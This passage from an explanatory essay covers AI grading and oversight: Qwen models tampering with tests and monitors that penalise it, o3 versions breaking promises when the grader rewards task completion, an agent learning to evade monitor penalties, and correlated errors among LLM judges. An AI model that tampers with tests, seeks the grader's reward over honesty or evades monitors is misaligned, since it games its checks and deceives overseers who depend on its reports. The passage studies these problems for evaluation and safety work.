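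In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) tried several of these protections in training. They removed later changes from the code's history, which might reveal the solution, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. A Qwen model still tampered with tests in 3.7% of its attempts and with the surrounding test software in 8.3%. Those attempts passed less often than average, though the model may have tampered more on difficult tasks. Attempts in which the model found a published solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

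The team then added a monitor that checked the model's commands, file access and network use for suspicious behaviour, and penalised that behaviour during training. Across three sets of programming problems, the share that the model solved with a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it solved without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

These figures come from the same kind of monitor that penalised the model, so they count an attempt as clean if the monitor missed its shortcut. The agent in the apple simulation learned to evade this kind of penalty. To reduce the risk, the Qwen Team had another AI agent regularly inspect new attempts for unfamiliar tricks, and added those tricks to the monitor's list. A separate monitor that never affects training would provide better evidence that the cheating had stopped.

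### Models that learn what the grader likes

Even a perfectly isolated grader can reward bad work by mistake. The Qwen Team also trained models to build web pages, with a language model as the grader. When the grader saw only the code and fixed screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code, without tampering with the grader. When the grader instead clicked through the finished page and observed what happened, the pages improved and the code length stayed stable.

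A more general danger is that a model learns to look for the grader's preferences in every task and follow them. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader's preferences behaves just like one that follows its developers' preferences whenever the two agree.

The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two disagree. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain behaviour $f$ and the developer preferred its opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The difference between the copies measures how far the model sides with the grader:

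$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

The documents described only what each party wanted and never how an AI responded, so the model had no example to copy. Putting the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but the model might have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

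| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents that said the grader wanted honesty made the larger difference. They did so even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward.

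The pattern also appeared in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

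Højmark and colleagues then examined a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to change the tests. Its average grader gap on one point of coding style was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. For a second model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, so learning to cheat on tests had probably made the models attend more to graders in general.

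The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was uncertain on some of them. The versions of o3 tested were also not the ones OpenAI released. Still, the result implies that a good score on any test of a model's honesty might mean only that the model expects the grader to reward honesty.

Penalising dishonest answers may not solve this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, warns that such training may change only what the model believes its graders reward. The model would then behave honestly wherever it expected dishonesty to be penalised, and the feedback would look the same as if the training had worked.

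## Does a model's claim gain support when it arrives through several channels?

A claim gains no support from reaching a model several times if every copy comes from the same statement and nobody checked it along the way. The model may still become more confident, and so may a grader that sees the claim in several places. This can happen without tampering or reward-seeking, even when every record in the pipeline is genuine.

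Suppose a chat model tells a user that a museum opened in 1931, when it opened in 1934. The app saves the wrong date in a memory file, which the model reads at the start of later conversations. Another agent summarises the conversation for a shared log and includes the date. The user then pastes the answer into a new chat and asks for a short history of the museum. The model now has the date from a memory file, a log and a user. A language model that grades the new answer may see all three and mark down a response that gives the correct date. The signatures on the three records would be valid, because each record came from the source it names.

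In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a man buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true. The example ends a passage about someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check his memory by picturing the page of the timetable. If he can't test the picture, it can't confirm his first memory, because "justification consists in appealing to something independent". A model that checks a date against its own saved note is in much the same position. The passage belongs to Wittgenstein's argument about whether a language could be private to one person. The point about newspapers holds on every reading of that argument, though all of the readings are controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*.

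If a page of the paper is smudged, a second copy shows what the editors printed. Similarly, three matching records are good evidence that the model gave the date as 1931, which is useful to a developer who suspects that someone has edited the log. But they are no better evidence of when the museum opened than the model's first statement was.

### The arithmetic of agreement

A yes-or-no question, such as whether the museum opened before 1933, might start with both answers equally likely. If a source that is right 70% of the time then answers yes, the odds in favour of yes become 7 to 3. Each further yes from an equally reliable and independent source multiplies the odds by 7/3 again. "Independent" here means that, whatever the true answer is, one source's mistakes don't make the others' mistakes more or less likely.

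| Reports that answer yes | Odds in favour | Chance that yes is correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Three from independent sources | 343 to 27 | 93% |
| One report and two copies of it | 7 to 3 | 70% |

Copies of a report add no support for its claim, because they would agree with the original whether it was right or wrong. A system that counts the original and two copies as three independent reports will assign 93% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time, so about 30 answers in 100 will be wrong rather than the expected 7.

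The same mistake can distort training. Suppose a language model labels response A as better than response B, and the label enters the dataset three times, once from the original job, once from a log and once from an agent that copied the log. One person, who hasn't seen any of this, prefers B. If $q$ is the fitted probability that A is preferred, a Bradley–Terry model chooses the $q$ that makes the recorded labels most probable:

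$$\max_q\; q^3(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

If the model's label were counted once, it would balance the person's, and $q$ would be one half. The copies turn this tie into a 75% preference for A, which gives A a lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. Reinforcement learning can then magnify the lead, as it does a slight preference for flattery. With a penalty strength of $\beta=1$, A's odds against B grow by a factor of 3, but with $\beta=0.1$ the factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A real reward model shares its parameters across many pairs, so it wouldn't fit this one exactly, but the copies would still pull it towards A.

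### When a second believer adds evidence

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in human testimony. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Another is a rumour, which becomes no more credible when a second and third person repeat it if the hearer knows they all accepted it uncritically.

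Goldman's argument uses the same odds as the table above. Let $X$ stand for one expert believing a claim and $Y$ for another expert believing it too. The two beliefs together multiply the odds in favour of the claim by

$$\frac{P(X\mid \text{true})}{P(X\mid \text{false})}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,\text{true})}{P(Y\mid X,\text{false})}$$

The left-hand fraction is the evidence from the first expert alone, and the right-hand fraction is what the second expert adds. If the second expert blindly follows the first, they will agree whether the claim is true or false, so the right-hand fraction is 1/1 and the second expert adds no evidence.

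A less devoted follower gives the same result. If he adopts 80% of the guru's beliefs, and is just as likely to adopt a false one as a true one, the fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A repeated claim adds no support exactly when, given the reports already in hand, the repetition was just as likely whether the claim was true or false.

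A majority of channels can favour the answer that the evidence makes less likely. Suppose five channels repeat one model's yes, two independent sources answer no, and every original source is right 70% of the time. Yes wins a vote by five to two, but counting the model's answer once gives odds for yes of $\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{3}{7}=\frac{3}{7}$, or a 30% chance of being correct.

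Goldman describes two ways a second believer can add evidence. She may reach her belief independently of the first, as when two people witness the same event from different places. Or she may start from the first believer's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. In either case, she might have rejected the claim if it had been false.

Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, replied that dependent opinions are not worthless in general, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. People choose their gurus, for example, and if they are more likely to choose a reliable one, a large following is some evidence that the guru is reliable. A rumour may also spread further when it is true, because some hearers know enough not to repeat a false one. Lackey (2013) also rejected the principle, arguing that people who rely on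 the same source may still each judge for themselves whether to believe it.

These objections do not refute Goldman's formula. A follower who chooses carefully, or a hearer who drops implausible rumours, is more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one, so the right-hand fraction is above 1. The objections do show that completely uncritical people are rarer than the guru example suggests. Software is different because a memory file stores whatever text the app sends it, and a log that records every message would contain the claim whether it was true or false.

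Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that two or more people would agree, their shared belief supports a claim only as much as one of them believing it alone. A developer can apply this test before looking at any answers by asking whether a channel could have produced anything except a repetition. A channel can pass the test and still add no support. For example, a log that drops a random fifth of all messages is unpredictable, but a claim's appearance in it adds no support because the log drops true and false claims at the same rate.

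Often nobody knows how two opinions are connected. Goldman reports that the philosopher John Pollock suggested people may then treat the opinions as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because two experts in the same field have very often learned from the same third person or group, even if they have never influenced each other. His reply applies at least as strongly to language models, which may share training data or descend from the same earlier model.

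### How much one source can support

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, turns the idea into a general definition for systems in which many AI agents report on the same question. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown truth, $R$ the reports the system already has and $Z$ a new report. The new report adds nothing if

$$I(\Theta;Z\mid R)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil because it increases the apparent support for a claim, as a Sybil attack increases the apparent number of people. An honest agent can produce one unintentionally by forwarding a message.

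Goldman's condition concerns one observed agreement, while Bara's covers every report that the new source might have made. Neither condition depends on wording, so a translation, a critique in different terms or a longer argument may add nothing. But the definition does depend on what the system has already seen. If a grader never saw the model's original answer about the museum, the memory note is the first report of the date it has received and counts in full.

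The reports may all descend from one original observation, which Bara calls an evidence root. It could be a document, a measurement or a single statement. If $E$ is the root, and agents produce the reports $Y_1$ to $Y_m$ from it and nothing else, then

$$I(\Theta;Y_1,\ldots,Y_m)\le I(\Theta;E)$$

However many summaries a document has, they cannot together contain more information about the truth than the document itself. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. A later summary can still be useful, because it may include something the first left out.

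A similar limit applies to juries. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem implies that a large jury is almost certain to be right if its members judge independently and each does better than chance. With 101 jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.9% of cases. Real jurors, however, all hear the same evidence. Bara describes a 2004 model by Dietrich and List in which votes depend on that shared evidence instead of directly on the truth, and the guarantee can fail. If the evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten, even a vast jury of perfect reasoners will be right only 90% of the time.

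### Reading the same document again

A second reader can correct the first one's slips, so several readings of one document are usually worth more than one. Bara works out how much more in a simple model where the truth is a number. The document's figure differs from the truth by a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Each agent that reads the document adds its own random error, with variance $\nu^2$. Averaging $m$ readings reduces the reading errors but leaves the document's error as it was, so the average has an error variance of $\sigma^2+\nu^2/m$. Its precision, which is one divided by that variance, is

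$$J_m=\frac{m}{\nu^2+m\sigma^2}$$

As $m$ grows, $J_m$ approaches but never exceeds $1/\sigma^2$, the precision of the document itself. If the reports are exact copies, $\nu^2$ is zero and a single report already reaches this limit.

A developer may find it easier to think in terms of the effective number of reports, meaning how many fully independent reports would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Let $\rho$ be the share of each report's error variance that comes from the document, $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$. Then

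$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

Survey researchers have long used the same formula to correct for interviewing people who resemble one another. With $\sigma^2=\nu^2=1$, half of each report's error variance comes from the document:

| Number of reports | Precision, all from one document | Effective number of reports | Precision, each from its own document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
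| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 16.00 |

Thirty-two readings of one document therefore provide slightly less information than two independent reports. A system that treated them as 32 independent reports would overstate its precision by a factor of more than 16. In Bara's simulation with these values, such a system's 95% intervals contained the truth only 38% of the time.

Bara then tested a small, real language model, in the class of Anthropic's Haiku models, in more than 20,000 calls. The model had to work out a fictional company's total revenue from a short memo. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, another's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth since an earlier quarter. The memo's figures differed from the true revenue by a random amount, so even a perfect reader would have made some error.

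In 300 test cases, the model read one memo up to 32 times. When a program combined the estimates as if they were independent, its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one reading but only 26.3% of the time with 32. The intervals kept narrowing as readings were added, although the estimates hardly improved.

Another test held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the program's intervals contained the truth 40.0% of the time. When each report came from a separate memo, the figure was 92.7%, the same as for a program that accounted for which reports shared a memo. The failure therefore came from wrongly assuming independence, not from the number of reports.

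The program that used information about which reports shared a memo did much better with repeated readings, but its intervals still contained the truth as little as 85.0% of the time. It treated the errors in each reading as independent, but the model tended to make similar mistakes every time it read the same memo. Bara estimated the correlation between these errors at about 0.72. Averaging 32 readings would have reduced the error variance by about 65% if the errors had been independent, but it reduced it by 18%.

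Correlated reading errors lower the ceiling. If $\gamma$ is their correlation, the precision can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2}$$

By Bara's estimates for this model, 32 readings have an effective number of only about 1.2, compared with 2.8 if the reading errors had been independent. Intervals from a program that allowed for the correlation contained the true value between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, which calls for some caution, but estimated its settings from 100 separate cases.

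The result matters to developers who ask one grader model to score the same answer many times and average the scores. Averaging will remove some random variation, but it can't remove a mistake that the grader makes every time. The figure of 1.2 may not apply to other graders, since it comes from one small model doing one kind of arithmetic. The experiments also tested only repeated reading. Bara leaves forwarding, in which agents pass a report along a chain, for later work. That test would be closer to the museum case.

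### Why the text of a report isn't enough

A pipeline that could recognise copies from their text would not need any record of their source. Bara proves that no method can do this reliably in general. Take two reports that both answer yes, from sources that are each right with probability $p$, and again suppose that both answers were equally likely at the outset. If one report is a copy of the other, yes is correct with probability $p$. If they are independent, the probability is

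$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

For $p=0.7$ these come to 70% and 84.5%. The reports look identical in both cases, so any fixed rule must give the same answer. Because the correct answers are 14.5 percentage points apart, that answer must be wrong by at least 7.2 points in one case. A rule that discounts repeated reports as copies will therefore undervalue real corroboration, while one that gives every repeat full weight will overvalue copies.

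A developer who knows how common copying is can make a sensible compromise. Suppose half of all pairs are copies. Copies always agree, while independent sources that are each right 70% of the time agree on only 58% of questions, so agreement is a sign of copying. When both sources say yes, the chance that yes is correct is therefore about 75%. That is the best estimate for such pairs as a group, but it is too high for copied pairs and too low for independent ones.

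The theorem also covers only one pair of reports on one question. Over a thousand questions, two sources that never disagreed would look very different from two that disagreed 42% of the time. That track record is evidence from outside the two reports, and a pipeline can use it only if it records which source each report came from.

Bara also tested a common way to remove duplicates, which converts the explanation in each report into numbers that represent its meaning and groups reports whose numbers are similar. In 200 cases with fictional companies, four estimates came either from one memo or from four memos with independent evidence. A program attached explanations to the estimates, using either similar or varied wording. Varying the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. When the same estimates from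 a single memo came with varied wording, the intervals contained the truth 12.5 percentage points less often than with similar wording.

Changing the similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. Where the wording was misleading, the method either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo at every threshold.

This test was very hard for the method because the program wrote the explanations without looking at the estimates or the model's own reasoning, so no method that read only the explanations could have identified the source. The experiment shows that wording can mislead a duplicate filter completely, but not how often ordinary wording does so. An agent that copies another's report often keeps some of the original phrases, which a filter could catch.

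### Relays that know something, and tests

An agent that passes on a claim may know something about the subject. A language model asked only to summarise a conversation might notice that the museum's date is wrong and correct it or leave it out. Bara accepts this as an exception, because a model may have learned something in training that is missing from the reports it is given. To keep such knowledge out of the experiments, Bara invented the companies and checked that the model couldn't estimate their revenue from their names alone.

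Goldman's formula can measure how much evidence this kind of relay adds. Suppose an agent passes on 95% of true claims but only 60% of false ones. When it repeats a claim, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by $0.95/0.60$, or about 1.6, which raises a 70% chance to 79%. If the agent leaves the claim out, the chance falls to 23%. A relay that filters claims this way therefore provides evidence both when it repeats a claim and when it omits one, but developers can use the omissions only if they record what the agent dropped.

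The gain is smaller if the agent is another copy of the model that made the claim. Both copies have the same parameters, so most of the information in the second has already influenced the first one's answer. Three such agents may also catch and miss the same mistakes, and then the second and third add little. An agent relaying a report can also make it worse by misreading it or leaving out a qualification.

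Testing a program usually adds much more support, because the result depends on what the program does as well as on what the model claimed about it. Suppose a model's programs are correct 70% of the time, and a set of tests passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 9.5 and raises the probability to 96%. If the model wrote the tests and misunderstood the task in the same way as when it wrote the program, the tests might pass 90% of its faulty programs, and a pass would raise the probability only to 71%.

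Running the same tests again on the same machine adds almost no evidence, unless the results vary by chance. A proof checker leaves less room for luck than a test does, because it checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. A proof that passes is strong evidence for the theorem as the model wrote it, but it doesn't show that this is the theorem the user asked for.

The evidence comes from running the test, so a model's statement that all tests passed is only another claim. Wittgenstein makes a closely related distinction, in the passage about the timetable, between imagining the result of an experiment and having one. A pipeline should take the result directly from the protected machine that ran the test.

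### What a signed relay proves

In large systems, agents pass on approvals as well as facts. Suppose an agent wants to delete a batch of old feedback and needs the data manager's permission. A second agent sends it a signed message stating that the manager has approved. Two more agents sign and forward that message. The signatures show which agents sent the messages and that nobody altered them on the way, but not that the manager approved the deletion, because all three messages depend on the second agent's report.

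If the manager signed the exact list of records to be deleted, that would be much better evidence of her approval, and the number of agents that carried it would no longer matter. But it would not prove that she had looked at the records. An approval shows that someone checked only if it includes something they could not have produced without checking, such as the errors found in a sample. The same is true of a "reviewed" field in a feedback record. If reviewers can fill it in without opening the item, completed fields show only that someone filled them in, however many there are.

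*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a message's route from its authority. When one instance of Claude directs others, it should treat their outputs as information, not as instructions from a principal (a party whose instructions Claude should give weight to). Claude should take note of instructions in an email or a search result without simply obeying them. It should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

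Those rules concern whose instructions count, which is separate from how likely a statement is to be true. An agent with no authority may still be a reliable source, and the constitution allows Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless clear evidence shows it is faulty. Both matter for a relayed approval. The agent that received the message about the deletion has a report that permission exists, and should weigh it by how reliable the reporting agent is and how much harm a mistake would do.

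How much proof a message needs also depends on what it asks for. If text in a user's message claims to come from the business that runs the app, the constitution lets Claude be less wary when the text asks for more caution, since Claude would accept that request from the user anyway. By the same reasoning, a relayed order to keep the old feedback needs less proof than a relayed permission to delete it, because if the order is false, the company has only stored some records longer than necessary.

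Full records of who passed what to whom would let the agent trace all three messages to one report, and a shared source is a good reason to discount their agreement. The records would be less useful for proving that two reports are independent, because the reports may share a source that nobody recorded. As Bara points out, two datasets with different names may describe the same group of people, and two documents may both rely on a third that neither cites.

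## How independent are different models and graders?

Different language models make many of the same mistakes, so replacing one grader with a panel adds only some of the missing independence. In one carefully measured case, nine judges from seven developers provided about as much information as two independent judges would. Panels can still improve accuracy, particularly where there are many ways to be wrong. Developers can use a few hundred labelled items to measure how much their own graders' errors overlap.

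### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On those questions, the two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on Helm, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong options at random.

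Those baselines are probably too low. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two independent respondents would agree more often than random guessing predicts.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, after allowing for other factors. Models with the same architecture or a similar size also agreed more often. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than company. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A grader's brand name is therefore a poor guide to its origins.

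### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

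Kohli then measured how far the judges' errors overlapped. The correlation between two judges is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 if their errors overlap only as often as chance predicts. It averaged 0.391 over the 36 possible pairs of judges. The formula for the effective number of reports then gives

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=\frac{9}{4.128}\approx 2.18$$

Five of the judges were equivalent, on average, to 1.96 independent judges. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

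All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, multiplying their error rates predicts 0.04 such items, and Kohli still expected fewer than one after allowing for some items being harder. Voting cannot recover the correct label for these items because no judge chose it. On 29 of the 51, all nine judges chose the same wrong label. They were unanimous on 319 items in total, so 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

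Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items, 36 were in the third of the data on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label got half the votes. But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

The pattern was similar in three more tests. In one of them, RewardBench, the judges choose the better of two responses, as graders do in preference training.

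| Test | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preference pairs (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is somewhat unfair, because a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best. The panel's shortfall relative to the last column is harder to justify.

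Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation to 0.456. Dawid and Skene's method lowered accuracy on the main set to 70.7%, probably because it counted shared errors as evidence of reliability. Across all four tests, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

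Human raters' judgments also overlap, but less than models' do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That estimate draws labels from a common pool as if the raters were interchangeable, so it is weak evidence about a particular team of ten, who might all consult the same chatbot.

### What an average correlation leaves out

The effective number of judges summarises how they overlap in pairs, and it can hide how often they all fail together. Suppose two panels of three judges each answer four yes-or-no questions:

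| Question | Wrong judges in panel A | Wrong judges in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

Every judge is wrong half the time, and any two judges in a panel are both wrong on exactly one question in four, as expected if their errors were independent. Both panels therefore have an average correlation of zero and an effective number of three judges. In panel A, the three judges are never all wrong on the same question, but the majority is wrong on three of the four. In panel B, all three judges are wrong on one question, and the majority is right on the other three.

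Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a pool that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to their average pairwise correlation predicted only 2.1%. The gap grew with the size of the pool, so pairwise figures are least reliable for large panels, which people might expect to be the safest.

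The format of the questions also affects how often all models fail on the same question. For every one of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. If enough models guess among four options, one of them will often be right by luck.

### Shared mistakes and faulty answer keys

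Mistakes in an answer key can make good models look as if they share a weakness. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, two perfect models will both lose marks on that same 3% and no others, so their measured errors will have a correlation of 1. This could explain part of the finding that more accurate models have more similar errors, since mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their measured errors.

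In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions asking for rough numerical estimates, such as how much water a city uses in a day. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to fall above or below the truth.

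The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes thirty equivalent to 1.65. When five copies of a model revised their answers after seeing one another's, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the error they shared on each question hardly changed.

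To look for faulty answer keys, the researchers flagged 29 questions where the models agreed closely with one another but differed from the key by a factor of more than 30. Four had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the average error the models shared by only 5.3%, so faulty keys were not its main cause. The check can miss faulty questions on which the models disagree.

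In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 open models whether fixed claims were true, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answer from each model's internal activity. Errors were correlated across models even on a set of curated statements with almost no faulty labels, at 0.28 for the models' answers and 0.36 for the probes. The correlations were lower, at 0.24 and 0.19, on the dataset with the least reliable labels. Faulty labels are therefore probably not the main cause, since they would be more likely to produce higher correlations on that dataset.

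They also show why a grader from another family may help less than its lower correlation suggests. If two graders wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two graders each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both graders accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing each grader's error rate to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%. In the experiments, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, and shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate grader can therefore be a better choice than one from a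 different family.

### Shared errors in training

Reinforcement learning searches for responses that score well, so it will find a mistake that all the graders share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether combining several reward models prevents this. Combining them worked better than using one, especially when the models were pretrained from different random seeds instead of differing only in fine-tuning. But some exploits survived because all the reward models made similar errors.

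*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof consistent with this result. As a group of reward models grows, their independent errors average out, and training approaches the behaviour with the highest average score, which still includes any bias the models share. For example, if every reward model overrates long answers by half a point, averaging any number of them does not reduce that error, and training can then magnify it.

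A grader can also be too lenient towards models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

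The researchers measured similarity by how much more often two models gave the same answers than their accuracy would predict. Even among equally accurate models, all nine judges gave higher marks to those more similar to themselves, with correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65. Stopping a model from grading itself therefore doesn't remove the bias. Kim and colleagues describe a likely mechanism, in which a judge marks another model's wrong answer as correct because it would give the same answer itself. If the model being graded is in training, the reward reinforces the mistake.

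Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when the two models had made different mistakes before this training.

### When a panel helps

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible wrong answers, because models that make mistakes are then less likely to give the same one. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write twelve solutions to each problem, then chose the solution whose answer had the most support among four models that had each solved the problem separately. On 674 olympiad problems, this method chose a correct solution 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for taking the most common of the twelve answers and 62.2% for letting a model score the solutions.

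All four models agreed on 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and those unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. Liu inspected the six science questions on which the panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in a form the marking program didn't recognise, and another gave the expected quantity in different units.

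Disagreement between graders is much less useful for detecting errors in preference labels than in mathematics answers. Two models that both get a mathematics problem wrong will often disagree, because there are many possible wrong answers, and their disagreement reveals the error. Two graders that both mislabel a preference pair always agree, because there is only one wrong label.

A model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected, mostly by asking a model the same question 50 times. More consistent answers were more often right, but the relationship was weak. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. In a smaller check, GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose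 the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number is small. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 judge configurations for checking labels on products in online shops. Their correlation averaged 0.36, so they were worth only about 2.6 independent judges, yet together they were more accurate than any one of them. Kohli's tests may have come out differently partly because of how evenly matched the judges were. Chen found that a majority vote of three models was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard test, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, a panel of three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points.

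Choosing different developers is a less dependable way to get variety:

| Source | Task | Error correlation within a family | Across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Liu | Mathematics and science | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
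| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Numerical estimates | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last row compares each model's average error on a question. Averaging removes random variation and raises the correlation, so only the difference between that row's two figures is comparable with the other rows. Using a model from another family usually helps a little. Liu measured a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, so switching to any other model helped more than switching families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

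### Measuring a pipeline's own graders

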